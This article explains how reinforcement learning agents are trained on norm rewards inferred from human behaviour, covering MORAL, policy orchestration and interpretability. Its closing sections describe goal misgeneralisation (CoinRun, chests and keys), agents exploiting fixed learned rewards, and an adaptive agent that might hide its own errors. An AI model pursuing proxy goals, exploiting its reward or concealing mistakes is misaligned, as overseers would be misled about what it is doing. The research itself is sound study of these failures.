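# Explaining the trade-offs of reinforcement learning agents trained on learned norms

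## Background: rewards, norms and weighted sums

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. In most applications, a designer writes the scoring rule. Some agents must also follow unwritten norms, such as stopping for a person who needs help or leaving other people's property intact, and researchers infer scores for these norms from human behaviour. Such an agent trains on several scores at once, and numerical weights determine which score takes priority when they conflict. Explaining the agent's trade-offs therefore requires describing the scores, the weights and the behaviour that training produced from them.

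### The agent and its reward

One example is a delivery robot that moves across a square grid. Some cells are delivery points, some hold people who need help, and some hold vases, which break when the robot drives over them. The robot has a fixed number of steps, so helping people leaves less time to deliver packages. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses a richer version of this world to test its method of the same name, which trains one agent on several learned rewards.

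The *state* is the information available to the robot at a given moment, namely its own position and those of the delivery points, people and vases. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as moving one cell, interacting with a neighbouring cell or standing still. A *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state, from stochastic ones, which give each possible action a probability.

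After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that the *reward function* computes from the state and the action. Suppose that this function pays +1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. The *return* is the total over a whole run, usually with a discount for rewards that come late:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery ten steps away counts for about 0.35. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also estimate a *Q-value* for each action in a state, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

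This reward function does not penalize the agent for breaking a vase. *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021) mentions a delivery robot that might destroy any object in its way to finish its tasks sooner. The designer could subtract a point for every broken vase, but would also have to anticipate everything else that people avoid without being told, such as umbrella stands and wet paint.

Reinforcement learning is called "deep" when a neural network with several layers represents the policy or the Q-values. A table with one row for each state is enough in a very small world, but on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, twelve delivery points alone can be arranged in about 10²⁰ ways, too many for any table. The network takes a description of the state as input, and each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the parameters), adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. Training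 changes the parameters gradually so that actions with high returns become more probable. The network can then respond to arrangements that did not occur in training, which a table cannot do, but it has no row to look up when someone asks about a particular turn.

### Learning a reward function from people

Some goals are hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of raw sensor readings, and it is unclear which function. The alternative is to estimate the reward function from data about people.

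*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which demonstrated behaviour scores well, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for the behaviour. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most algorithms alternate between two coupled steps. Typically, one step finds a policy that does well under the current guess at the reward function, and the other compares this policy with the demonstrations and changes the guess so that the demonstrations score higher than the policy. The loop ends when the policy's behaviour is hard to tell apart from the demonstrations.

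A reward function can score situations that nobody demonstrated. Imitation is simpler, but it teaches an agent which action people took in which state, which gives it little guidance in unfamiliar states. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million recorded trips to estimate how travellers trade traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. A program can use such an estimate to recommend routes beyond the recorded ones.

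Reward functions inferred from demonstrations are generally not *identifiable*, in the statistical sense that the available data do not determine a single reward function. If people steer around vases, the reward function may penalise broken vases, penalise contact with anything round, or favour wide gaps. It may even be zero everywhere, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, because all behaviour is then equally good, including the demonstrations.

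*Preference learning* asks less of people. They need not perform the task themselves; they watch two short recordings of behaviour and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. To get from such choices to a reward function one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that item A beats item B to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a clip is e raised to the power of its total reward R, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out for single items, the model becomes

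P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) is the sum of the rewards over all the steps in clip A. Two clips with equal totals give a probability of one half. When A leads by 1, the probability is 0.73, and when it leads by 3, it is 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

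Fitting the model means adjusting the reward function until the choices that people made become as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding 5 to both does not change any probability. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score of a learned reward function as an absolute measure of value. The model also underestimates human error, because it implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, whatever the clips show.

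### What "norm" means here

In ordinary speech a norm can be what people do or what they ought to do. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) uses the established terms *descriptive* norms, for what most people do, and *injunctive* norms, for what people approve or disapprove of. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases the distinction on people's expectations. According to the summary of her account in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), people follow a fashion because they expect others to follow it, but they queue both because they expect others to queue and because they believe others think they should. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions. They point out that a norm's content can be quite arbitrary.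 Communities punish breaches of "silly rules" as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent harm.

Work on learned norm rewards uses "norm" in a less demanding sense than any of these authors do. The algorithm receives a set of recorded runs, and a norm is any regularity in the conduct they contain. If all the demonstrators avoid vases, avoiding vases is a norm. If they also ignore people in the far corner of the grid, the algorithm will learn that too, since nothing in the data marks it as a lapse. A *norm reward* is then a reward function inferred from the behaviour or judgments of people who follow a norm, whether or not the norm is a good one. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as a limitation of inverse reinforcement learning that the inferred intent need not correspond to ethically acceptable goals. Peschl likewise separates the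 technical problem of getting human goals into a machine from the question of which values belong there. A user who hears that the robot "follows human norms" could easily assume that solving the first has settled the second, so an explanation should name the people whose conduct served as the model.

### Several rewards and one policy

With a norm reward for helping and another for vases, the robot receives a *vector* of rewards at each step, with one *component* each for deliveries, helping and vases. If each component is a count, with broken vases counted negatively, a run with eight deliveries, two people helped and three vases broken has the return (8, 2, −3). If the robot makes fewer deliveries but helps more people and breaks no vases, the return might be (5, 5, 0). Neither return is better until someone decides how much weight each component gets.

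The common way to decide is a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

Each *norm weight* w multiplies one component before the components are added. Turning several rewards into one number is called *scalarisation*, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the linear kind used here as by far the most popular for decision problems with several objectives. With all weights at 1, the considerate run scores 10 and the hasty one 7. If the weights on helping and on vases drop to 0.25, the considerate run scores 6.25 and the hasty one 7.75. A single policy trained on such a sum is called a *combined policy*. The weights may come from a designer or from people's choices. In the second case, the Bradley-Terry formula applies again, with the weighted sum in place of R and the weights as the unknowns. MORAL obtains its weights this way.

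Some policies are bad under any sensible weights. For example, a policy that averages (4, 5, −1) delivers less, breaks more and helps no more people than one that averages (5, 5, 0). A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy does better on one component without doing worse on another, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all such policies. Choosing among these policies is a matter of priorities, since a gain on one component always means a loss on another.

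Weighted sums can miss part of the Pareto front. The policies that are best for at least one choice of weights form the *convex coverage set*. Older work such as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) also calls this set the convex hull, a narrower use of the term than in geometry. Suppose that only three policies exist and that they average (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) in deliveries and people helped. The middle policy is Pareto-optimal, but with weights w and 1 − w it always scores 4, while at least one of the other two scores 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects it. If the robot may randomise, it can follow each of the other two policies half of the time and average (5, 5), which beats the middle policy on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the general point that the attainable returns of stochastic policies form a convex set, which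 rules out gaps of this sort.

### What there is to explain

Suppose the robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. The owner wants a *contrastive explanation*, an account of why the agent did one thing and not a stated alternative. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) work through such a case in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An agent with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by, say, 3.451, which is almost useless to the owner. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then argue that the agent overestimated the risk to the dog or that, even if the estimate was right, so small a risk was worth taking to save the vase.

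Hayes and colleagues can take the meaning of each objective for granted, because in their example "damage to property" measures damage to property. When a component is learned, the researcher may label it "avoid vases", but the function may respond to something else that appeared with vases in the demonstrations. A user may therefore need an explanation of what each component rewards, what the trained policy does, and how the weights set the *exchange rate* between components, which is how much of one objective the agent gives up for one unit of another.

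An answer about one of these does not settle the others. A robot with an accurate vase component and a heavy weight on it can still break vases if it rarely met any in training, because training only approximates the best policy. A robot whose weight on that component is close to zero may break no vases in a test if they happened to stand away from its delivery routes. The policy itself also raises several questions, and Saulières sorts methods for explaining agents by whether they address the whole policy, a particular sequence of steps or a single action.

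People use the word "interpretable" in two senses. In the stricter sense, a model is interpretable when people can read its workings directly. For example, a policy might be a short list of rules, such as "if a person is within two cells, help; otherwise head for the nearest delivery point". The rules themselves explain each action, and Saulières calls such explanations intrinsic. In the looser sense, an opaque model is also interpretable if someone can supply a *post-hoc explanation*, which is one produced for a finished model that was not built to be readable. An example is a simple set of rules fitted to imitate the robot's neural network. Such rules may match the network on most states and still be wrong about the state in which the vase broke. An explanation is *faithful* when it gives the actual cause of the behaviour rather than just a plausible one, and someone has to check separately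 whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful.

An agent can be interpretable in the strict sense in some parts and opaque in others. MORAL has a handful of weights that anyone can print and compare, but the learned components they multiply are neural networks, and so is the policy. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns Pareto-optimal policies "at the cost of interpretability".

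## Combining policies or combining rewards

Peschl and colleagues make that remark when comparing MORAL with *policy orchestration*, which trains one policy for the task and another for the norm and switches between them while the agent runs. MORAL instead trains a single policy on the sum of the rewards. A designer has to choose between the two methods early, and the choice limits what anyone can later tell a user about the agent.

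*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes three stages at which a designer can combine a task with a norm. At the data stage, the designer records runs of an agent trained on the task alone, mixes them with demonstrations of the norm and infers one reward function from the mixture. At the reward stage, the designer infers a norm reward from the demonstrations and adds it to the task reward. At the policy stage, the designer trains a policy on each reward and combines the policies. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the policy stage because an observer can then see which policy controls the agent at any moment. The 2019 journal version is titled *Teaching AI agents ethical values using reinforcement learning and policy orchestration*.

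### Policy orchestration

The experiment used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player's character eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Two capsules in the maze make the ghosts edible for a short time. The game awards 10 points for each of 97 dots, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. It subtracts 500 if a ghost catches Pac-Man and 1 for every step. The norm was not to eat ghosts, and following it lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370.

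Noothigattu and colleagues trained the task policy on the ordinary score, and it averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. To generate demonstrations for the norm policy, they trained a program to play with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten, then made it act at random in 3 per cent of steps to imitate human error. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 of its games to estimate a reward function with weights for four things: dots, winning, ghosts eaten and losing. In this function, the penalty for eating one ghost is as large as the reward for 342 dots and about four times the penalty for losing the game. A policy trained on it averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

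The third part, the orchestrator, is a *contextual bandit*. This is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few options after looking at a description of the situation, observes how well the chosen option did, and adjusts its estimates. Here the options are the two policies, and the description consists of a constant and the distance to the nearest edible ghost. The orchestrator estimates a score for each policy as a weighted sum of these two numbers. In training it draws the weights at random from the range that its experience supports and picks the policy with the higher score, so it still tries both policies while the evidence is thin. After each step it receives

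λ(r_norm + γV_norm) + (1 − λ)(r_task + γV_task)

where r_norm and r_task are the rewards for the step just taken. V_norm is the return that the norm policy could expect from the next state onwards, measured in norm reward, and V_task is the equivalent for the task policy. Without these two terms the orchestrator would ignore everything that happens after the next step. The user sets λ between 0, where the task policy always plays, and 1, where the norm policy always plays.

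Noothigattu and colleagues trained an orchestrator for each of many values of λ and tested each one on 100 games. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215, but almost none when it was above 0.22. Giving the norm a fifth of the weight therefore did not restrain the agent, although a user told of that weight might expect some restraint. At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to let the task policy play while no ghost was edible, give control to the norm policy once Pac-Man had eaten a capsule, and switch back when the effect wore off.

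Suppose that Pac-Man turns away from an edible ghost and a spectator asks why. The log shows that the norm policy was in control. In this experiment, it also shows why the orchestrator picked that policy, because the choice depends on a single distance that anyone can check. This is a good answer, but it relies on a deliberately simple description of the situation. Noothigattu and colleagues note that a designer could use many more features, and with a few hundred of them the reason for a switch would be much harder to state. Even with one feature, the log gives only the condition for the switch. Explaining why that condition leads to a switch also requires λ and the two estimated returns, which come from the task reward and the learned norm reward.

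The log also doesn't record what the policy in control is optimizing for. The norm policy eats dots and tries to clear the maze, since the inferred reward function rewards both. When it turns left towards a dot, the explanation "the norm policy was in control" is true but misleading, because the norm had nothing to do with the turn. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the policies may not be directly interpretable.

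### Adding a norm to the reward

*Ethics shaping* is one of the earlier attempts to combine at the reward stage. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use recordings of people doing unrelated tasks and assume that most people behave ethically most of the time. The algorithm estimates how likely a person would be to take each action in each state. It subtracts a penalty from the task reward when the agent favours an action that people almost never take, and adds a bonus when the agent neglects one that people nearly always take. In one test, a robot crossed a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The simulated humans were random walks that obeyed two rules with 95 per cent probability, and the robot learned to comfort more of the crying babies than they did.

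The shaping term may reveal little after successful training, although it seems easy to explain because it is zero except where the agent and people differ sharply. It compares people with the agent's current policy, so the bonus for comforting a baby disappears once the agent comforts babies as readily as people do. Noothigattu and colleagues object more simply that a method with only one policy has no transparency.

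### How MORAL learns rewards and weights

MORAL also combines rewards, but it learns several of them with neural networks and asks a person how to weigh them. It begins with a set of demonstrations from each expert, for example one who helps people and one who cleans dirty tiles. For each set it runs *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to imitate the expert. The other, the discriminator, receives single steps and estimates the probability that they came from the expert:

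D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the imitating policy takes action a in state s, and f is a function that the discriminator adjusts. If exp(f) is 0.3 for some step and the policy takes that action with probability 0.1, D is 0.75. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The policy therefore earns more reward by taking actions with a high f and by staying unpredictable. As the imitation improves, the discriminator has to refine f to keep distinguishing the policy from the expert. When training ends, MORAL keeps f as that expert's norm reward.

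The result is a vector of learned components, one for each expert, which MORAL rescales to make them comparable. A designer who already has a formula for the task can add it as another component. The weights are still open, and MORAL represents them by a probability distribution over all the weight vectors that remain plausible. At the start, every vector of non-negative weights up to length 1 is equally probable. MORAL then repeats a loop:

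1. It takes the average weights under the current distribution and trains the policy for a while on the resulting sum.
2. It shows a person two runs that the policy has recently produced and asks which is better.
3. It updates the distribution with Bayes' rule, using the Bradley-Terry model for the probability of the answer.

Suppose run A has eight deliveries and two people helped, run B has five of each, and the person prefers B. Under weights of 0.8 for deliveries and 0.2 for helping, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5, so the model gives the preference for B a probability of 0.14. With the weights reversed, A scores 3.2 and B still scores 5, so the probability is 0.86. If the two weight vectors were equally plausible before this answer, the second is now six times as plausible.

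People have limited patience, so MORAL is designed to choose useful questions. For each candidate pair, it computes how much of the distribution over weights each answer would eliminate, and takes the smaller amount as the pair's value. If nearly all plausible weights imply that the person will choose A, that answer would eliminate almost nothing, so the pair's value is low. The value is highest when different weights lead to different predictions and the average prediction is close to even. Searching all possible pairs would take too long, so MORAL samples pairs from the runs that the policy produces during training and keeps the best one for the next question.

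### What the combined policy imitates

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about the policy that results from fixed weights. Its starting point is that each learned reward function implies a probability distribution over whole runs, in which a run becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises. Call this distribution pᵢ for expert i. The theorem states that, for non-negative weights that add up to 1, the best policy is

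π* = arg min Σᵢ wᵢ D(π ‖ pᵢ)

where D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π(run)/pᵢ(run)) over the runs that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows large when the policy often does things that the expert would hardly ever do. "Best" refers to the weighted sum of rewards plus a bonus for unpredictability, which MORAL includes so that the policy keeps exploring.

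The proof follows from expanding each divergence into the policy's expected log-probability minus its expected reward under component i, plus a constant that does not depend on the policy. Adding the divergences with weights that total 1 gives the negative of the quantity that MORAL maximises, plus a constant. Minimising the weighted sum therefore maximises that quantity.

Mixing policies and mixing rewards can give the same two runs very different relative probabilities. Suppose the helping expert gives one run probability 0.1 and the cleaning expert gives it 0.001, while both give another run 0.05. Tossing a coin before each run to decide whose policy to follow produces the two runs about equally often, with probabilities of 0.0505 and 0.05. In a world without chance events, summing the rewards with equal weights leads to the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities. Before normalisation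 this is 0.01 for the first run and 0.05 for the second, so the combined policy strongly favours conduct that is reasonably likely under both experts. A designer could explain this to a user without inspecting any network. The geometric mean result holds only when every reward in the sum comes from this kind of inverse reinforcement learning. If the sum includes a hand-written task reward, the policy maximises that reward while the weighted divergences pull it towards the experts.

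### MORAL's experiments

The smaller of the two test worlds, *Emergency*, is a burning room of six by six cells with six people in it and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent has 75 steps. The hand-written task reward gives 0.1 for every step at the extinguisher and nothing for saving people, so MORAL had to learn that goal from 50 demonstrations by a program that saved as many people as it could. Another program then answered 25 questions, always preferring the run with more people saved and, in a tie, the run with more time at the extinguisher. The resulting policy saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.08 steps at the extinguisher.

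Peschl and colleagues also trained a single reward function on 1,000 answers of the same kind, using the method of Christiano and colleagues. That agent saved 5.62 people, about as many as MORAL given the variation between runs, but spent only 12.32 steps at the extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues suspect that the network lost what it had learned about the fire whenever new answers taught it more about saving people. The comparison is not quite even, because MORAL also had the task reward and the demonstrations, which the extra answers were meant to offset. MORAL's low number of questions is also less surprising given that it used them only to weigh two finished components, while the other method had to learn everything from the answers.

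*Delivery* is the full version of the delivery robot's world, with 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases. One set of demonstrations showed helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided vases. Peschl and colleagues tested whether a user could steer the agent to any reasonable balance of delivering, helping and cleaning. They ran MORAL once for every ratio made from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, such as 3:1:1 or 1:2:3. Each time, a program answered 25 questions by choosing the run whose proportions were closer to the target. Most of the resulting policies matched their ratios closely, and few were worse than another policy on every measure. The agent broke more vases when the weight on deliveries was high, as one would expect, since the task reward ignores vases.

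Peschl and colleagues also simulated a malicious user who always preferred the run with more broken vases. They left out the delivery reward and trained the agent on only the two learned components. The number of broken vases still fell over three training runs. Because the weights are non-negative, no choice of weights can turn the penalty into a reward if both components penalise broken vases. A developer could truthfully tell users that their answers cannot teach such an agent to smash vases. The researchers limit the claim to cases where every component leads to safe behaviour, a condition the delivery reward does not meet.

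The demonstrations and answers in these experiments were all synthetic, and people would be less consistent. When Peschl and colleagues replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the gap between the requested and actual ratios grew sharply, then more slowly as they added more noise. They also point out that random errors only approximate human ones.

### Is there a cost in interpretability?

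Peschl and colleagues say that MORAL produces Pareto-optimal policies, and accept that these are less interpretable. Combining rewards can produce better behaviour than switching between policies. Suppose the delivery robot has time for one trip. The nearest delivery point is three cells north, the nearest person is three cells south, and another delivery point and another person are side by side four cells east. The task policy heads north and the norm policy heads south, so whichever one the orchestrator picks, the robot either makes a delivery or helps someone. A policy trained on the sum of the rewards can go east and do both. The orchestrator cannot find this route by switching, because neither policy would take the first step east. Its estimates of the future have a related flaw, because V_norm and V_task are each calculated as if one policy stays in control from now on.

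The evidence for the gain is weaker than the argument for it. Peschl and colleagues compare MORAL with orchestration in a table of features, which lists deep learning and multiple experts among MORAL's advantages, but they did not run orchestration in either of their test worlds. MORAL's policies are Pareto-optimal only with respect to the learned components, and only if training finds the best policy for the weights. Peschl and colleagues warn that training may stop at a local optimum because the questions come from runs of the current policy.

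Neither group measured how well people understand its agents. MORAL clearly gives up the log of which component was in control at each moment, because a single network handles both helping and delivery. It also gives up separate estimates of future norm reward and future task reward, a loss the paper does not mention. The orchestrator needs both estimates, so a developer can read off how much eating a particular ghost would gain on one and lose on the other. In MORAL, the part of the network that predicts future reward outputs one number for the weighted sum. A designer could avoid this loss and still add up the rewards by training a separate predictor for each component alongside the same policy.

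MORAL still keeps its components separate outside the policy, which matters for justification. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, dismiss "it maximized the reward" as an uninformative reason for an action. They draw on philosophers' distinction between overall verdicts, such as "this was the right thing to do", and the contributory reasons that speak for or against an action. An explanation of a verdict should cite the contributory reasons, including those that were outweighed. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child did the right thing, but the promise still counts and explains why an apology is due. A single reward cannot represent the promise as a separate reason, because it records only one respect in which an action can be good or bad.

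If the robot helps a person and runs out of time for a delivery, MORAL's vector shows a gain on one component and a missing reward on the other. Orchestration keeps the same two scores, but its log records only which policy was selected. Knoks and Slavkovik would not be satisfied with either approach, because they doubt that reasons of different kinds are just numbers that can always be added up. They also require a moral theory to explain why something counts as a reason, and a function fitted to demonstrations does not provide one.

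The drawback is therefore real but narrower than the remark suggests. Unlike MORAL, orchestration can attribute each step to a named policy. But to explain why the orchestrator chooses one policy, or what that policy optimises, a developer has to examine learned rewards and a weight, just as with MORAL. The log is most useful when the norm applies only in situations that are easy to recognise, as in Pac-Man. It would help less in Delivery, where a person in need, a package and a vase may all be within a few cells of the robot.

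Researchers still propose both designs. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests an orchestrator that selects or blends three policies, one trained for virtue, one for good overall outcomes and one bound by explicit rules. Blending them would weaken orchestration's main advantage, because readers of the log could no longer attribute each step to a single policy.

### From one compromise to a set of policies

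Work on combining learned rewards has since moved away from the single compromise that MORAL produces. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward function for each of several teachers from comparisons of short clips, without demonstrations. It then trains six policies at once, each with its own weights on the teachers. An algorithm, rather than people's answers, determines these weights, spreading them out and adjusting them during training. At the end, each person chooses the policy that suits them best. LEMUR also keeps collecting comparisons and updating the reward functions as the policies improve, whereas MORAL's reward functions stay fixed once learned.

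Adikari and colleagues included MORAL in their tests on simulated robots and a lunar lander, with teachers who disagreed, for example, about speed and energy use. On a one-legged hopping robot, MORAL's returns rose until the middle of training and then fell steadily. Adikari and colleagues attribute the fall to the fixed reward functions, which the policy learns to exploit in situations that the demonstrations never covered. This is plausible, as Peschl and colleagues had also seen performance drop when they trained a new policy on a finished reward function. LEMUR's lead over MORAL is harder to interpret, because Adikari and colleagues report the best recent result for each teacher among the available policies. LEMUR has six policies and MORAL has one, so LEMUR has more chances to score well, and its results for two teachers may come from different policies.

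PbMORL also trains six policies, so comparing LEMUR with it is fairer. On a simulated running robot, Adikari and colleagues scored each method's best compromise policy with a measure that gives extra weight to the less satisfied teacher. LEMUR scored 4,886 and PbMORL 3,313. The teachers were again programs, except in a small trial where the researchers each gave 200 answers themselves.

In the same experiments, averaging network parameters failed as a way to combine policies. Adikari and colleagues trained one network for each teacher on the running robot, then averaged the parameters of the two networks. With 80 per cent of one network and 20 per cent of the other, the first teacher's return was about 2,330. With equal shares, it fell to 820 and the second teacher's return also fell, so the robot ran badly even though both original policies were competent.

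With MORAL, a developer can show the user one agent and a list of weights. LEMUR produces a set of policies, so the user can watch them side by side and see what one teacher would lose if the weights shifted toward the other. This comparison shows which trade-offs are available, but it does not explain how any policy chooses its actions, because each is still a neural network trained on learned rewards.

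Someone also has to choose a policy from the set. In the procedure that Hayes and colleagues call "review and adjust", users look at the results and pick another policy by hand. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose in *Adaptive Alignment* that the agent do this instead. It starts with a default policy, observes the user's facial expression or tone of voice after each run, estimates which objective fell short and switches to a different policy. To avoid abrupt changes, it can move to the closest policy on the Pareto front. The policies do not change. The paper presents a framework and reports no experiments.

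Their proposal raises the same question as the orchestrator, but on a longer time scale: a user whose robot behaves differently today will want to know which policy it now follows and why. The answer would depend on how the agent interpreted a frown. Harland and colleagues warn that an agent that reviews itself this way may hide its own errors, and they recommend that it explain how it decides on updates. They add that an explanation may have to come with some form of repair, since the agent learns that it chose the wrong policy only after acting on it.

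## Why deep reinforcement learning agents are hard to interpret

A deep reinforcement learning agent can learn an opaque policy even when its reward function is clear, so a better reward function does not guarantee an agent that is easier to explain. A policy can also be readable when the reward function behind it is wrong. Peschl nevertheless attributes the lack of interpretability to the reward function. In the abstract of his thesis on MORAL, he writes that specifying human intentions correctly in a reward function is very difficult, "which is why state-of-the-art methods lack interpretability".

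In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent's reward is clear but its policy is opaque. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and can never pull a box. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for placing all four. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. This reward function is easy to understand, yet Bush and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to show that a network trained on it plans its moves.

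Conversely, suppose a designer rewards the delivery robot only for deliveries and expresses its policy as two rules, "take the shortest route to the nearest delivery point" and "if a vase is in the way, drive on". The owner can see from these rules exactly why the vase broke, so the policy is fully interpretable even though the reward function is wrong. A better reward function would change the rules without making them easier to read.

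Peschl comes closer to the cause in his preface, where he writes that autonomous agents make decisions at a level of granularity that people cannot truly understand. This is true of policies regardless of the reward. His causal claim does hold for the part of an explanation that concerns the reward. When intentions are too hard to write down, the designer has to learn the reward function, and then nobody can simply read what the training rewarded.

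### Where the opacity comes from

In an ordinary program, an engineer can look up the variable that holds the distance to the nearest vase. A trained network has no named variables, and that information may be spread over many numbers or missing altogether. Even the small Sokoban agent has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for each of the 64 squares. The network updates these 6,144 numbers three times before each move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) examines a separately trained network of the same design for a slightly larger grid. In that network, the stage that turns memory into a move alone has about 0.8 million parameters.

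Delayed effects make agents even harder to interpret. Anyone can compare a photograph with the label a network gives it, but a push in Sokoban may look harmless and make the puzzle unsolvable thirty moves later. A full explanation of the push has to mention that later effect, even though it may have played no part in the network's choice. The network may have predicted what would follow, or it may have learned a reaction that happened to work over millions of attempts. The explanation "It pushed the box left to keep the corridor free" could be accurate for a network that predicts, but it would be false for one that only reacts.

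The training data are also harder to inspect than in other kinds of machine learning. A network that labels photographs learns from a fixed collection, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, and every change to its policy changes the situations it encounters next. Suppose an early version of the delivery robot finds good routes along the north wall. Later versions will practise mostly there, and their behaviour among the vases in the south will depend on a few runs by policies that no longer exist. Some methods search the training record for the experiences that most influenced a decision. An earlier survey, also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), points out that it is still unclear how a developer should use a list of such experiences to change the training.

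### When the policy pursues something else

A developer who fully understands the reward function may still describe the agent wrongly, because a policy need not pursue the reward it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin is the only thing rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

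In this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specifies. "Get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour either goal. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same identifiability problem. With a learned norm, the problem can arise twice, because the demonstrations may not determine the reward function, which in turn may not determine the agent's goal.

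Goal misgeneralisation differs from having the wrong reward function. If the vase component of a robot's reward function is faulty, the robot can score well on it and still break vases. A robot whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on the component, even though the component itself may be flawless. Langosco and colleagues produced an example that looks like a misjudged trade-off. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key, and trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made an effort to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. An observer could easily conclude that the designer had put a heavy weight on keys.

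The network's estimates of future reward, or return, did not reveal the goal either. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the return and guides the actor's training. In a test on 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, still heading right, while the critic's estimate fell. An expected return may therefore be a poor explanation for an action, because the critic may have learned a different goal from the actor.

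In principle, there is a way to find out what an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable a run would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function, averaged over many candidates, and compare this with its probability under an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. If the pursuit of a goal explains the run better, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate R:

P(R | run) ∝ P(run | R) × P(R)

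In a small grid world with one candidate goal per square, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The method amounts to inverse reinforcement learning with the trained agent as the demonstrator. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

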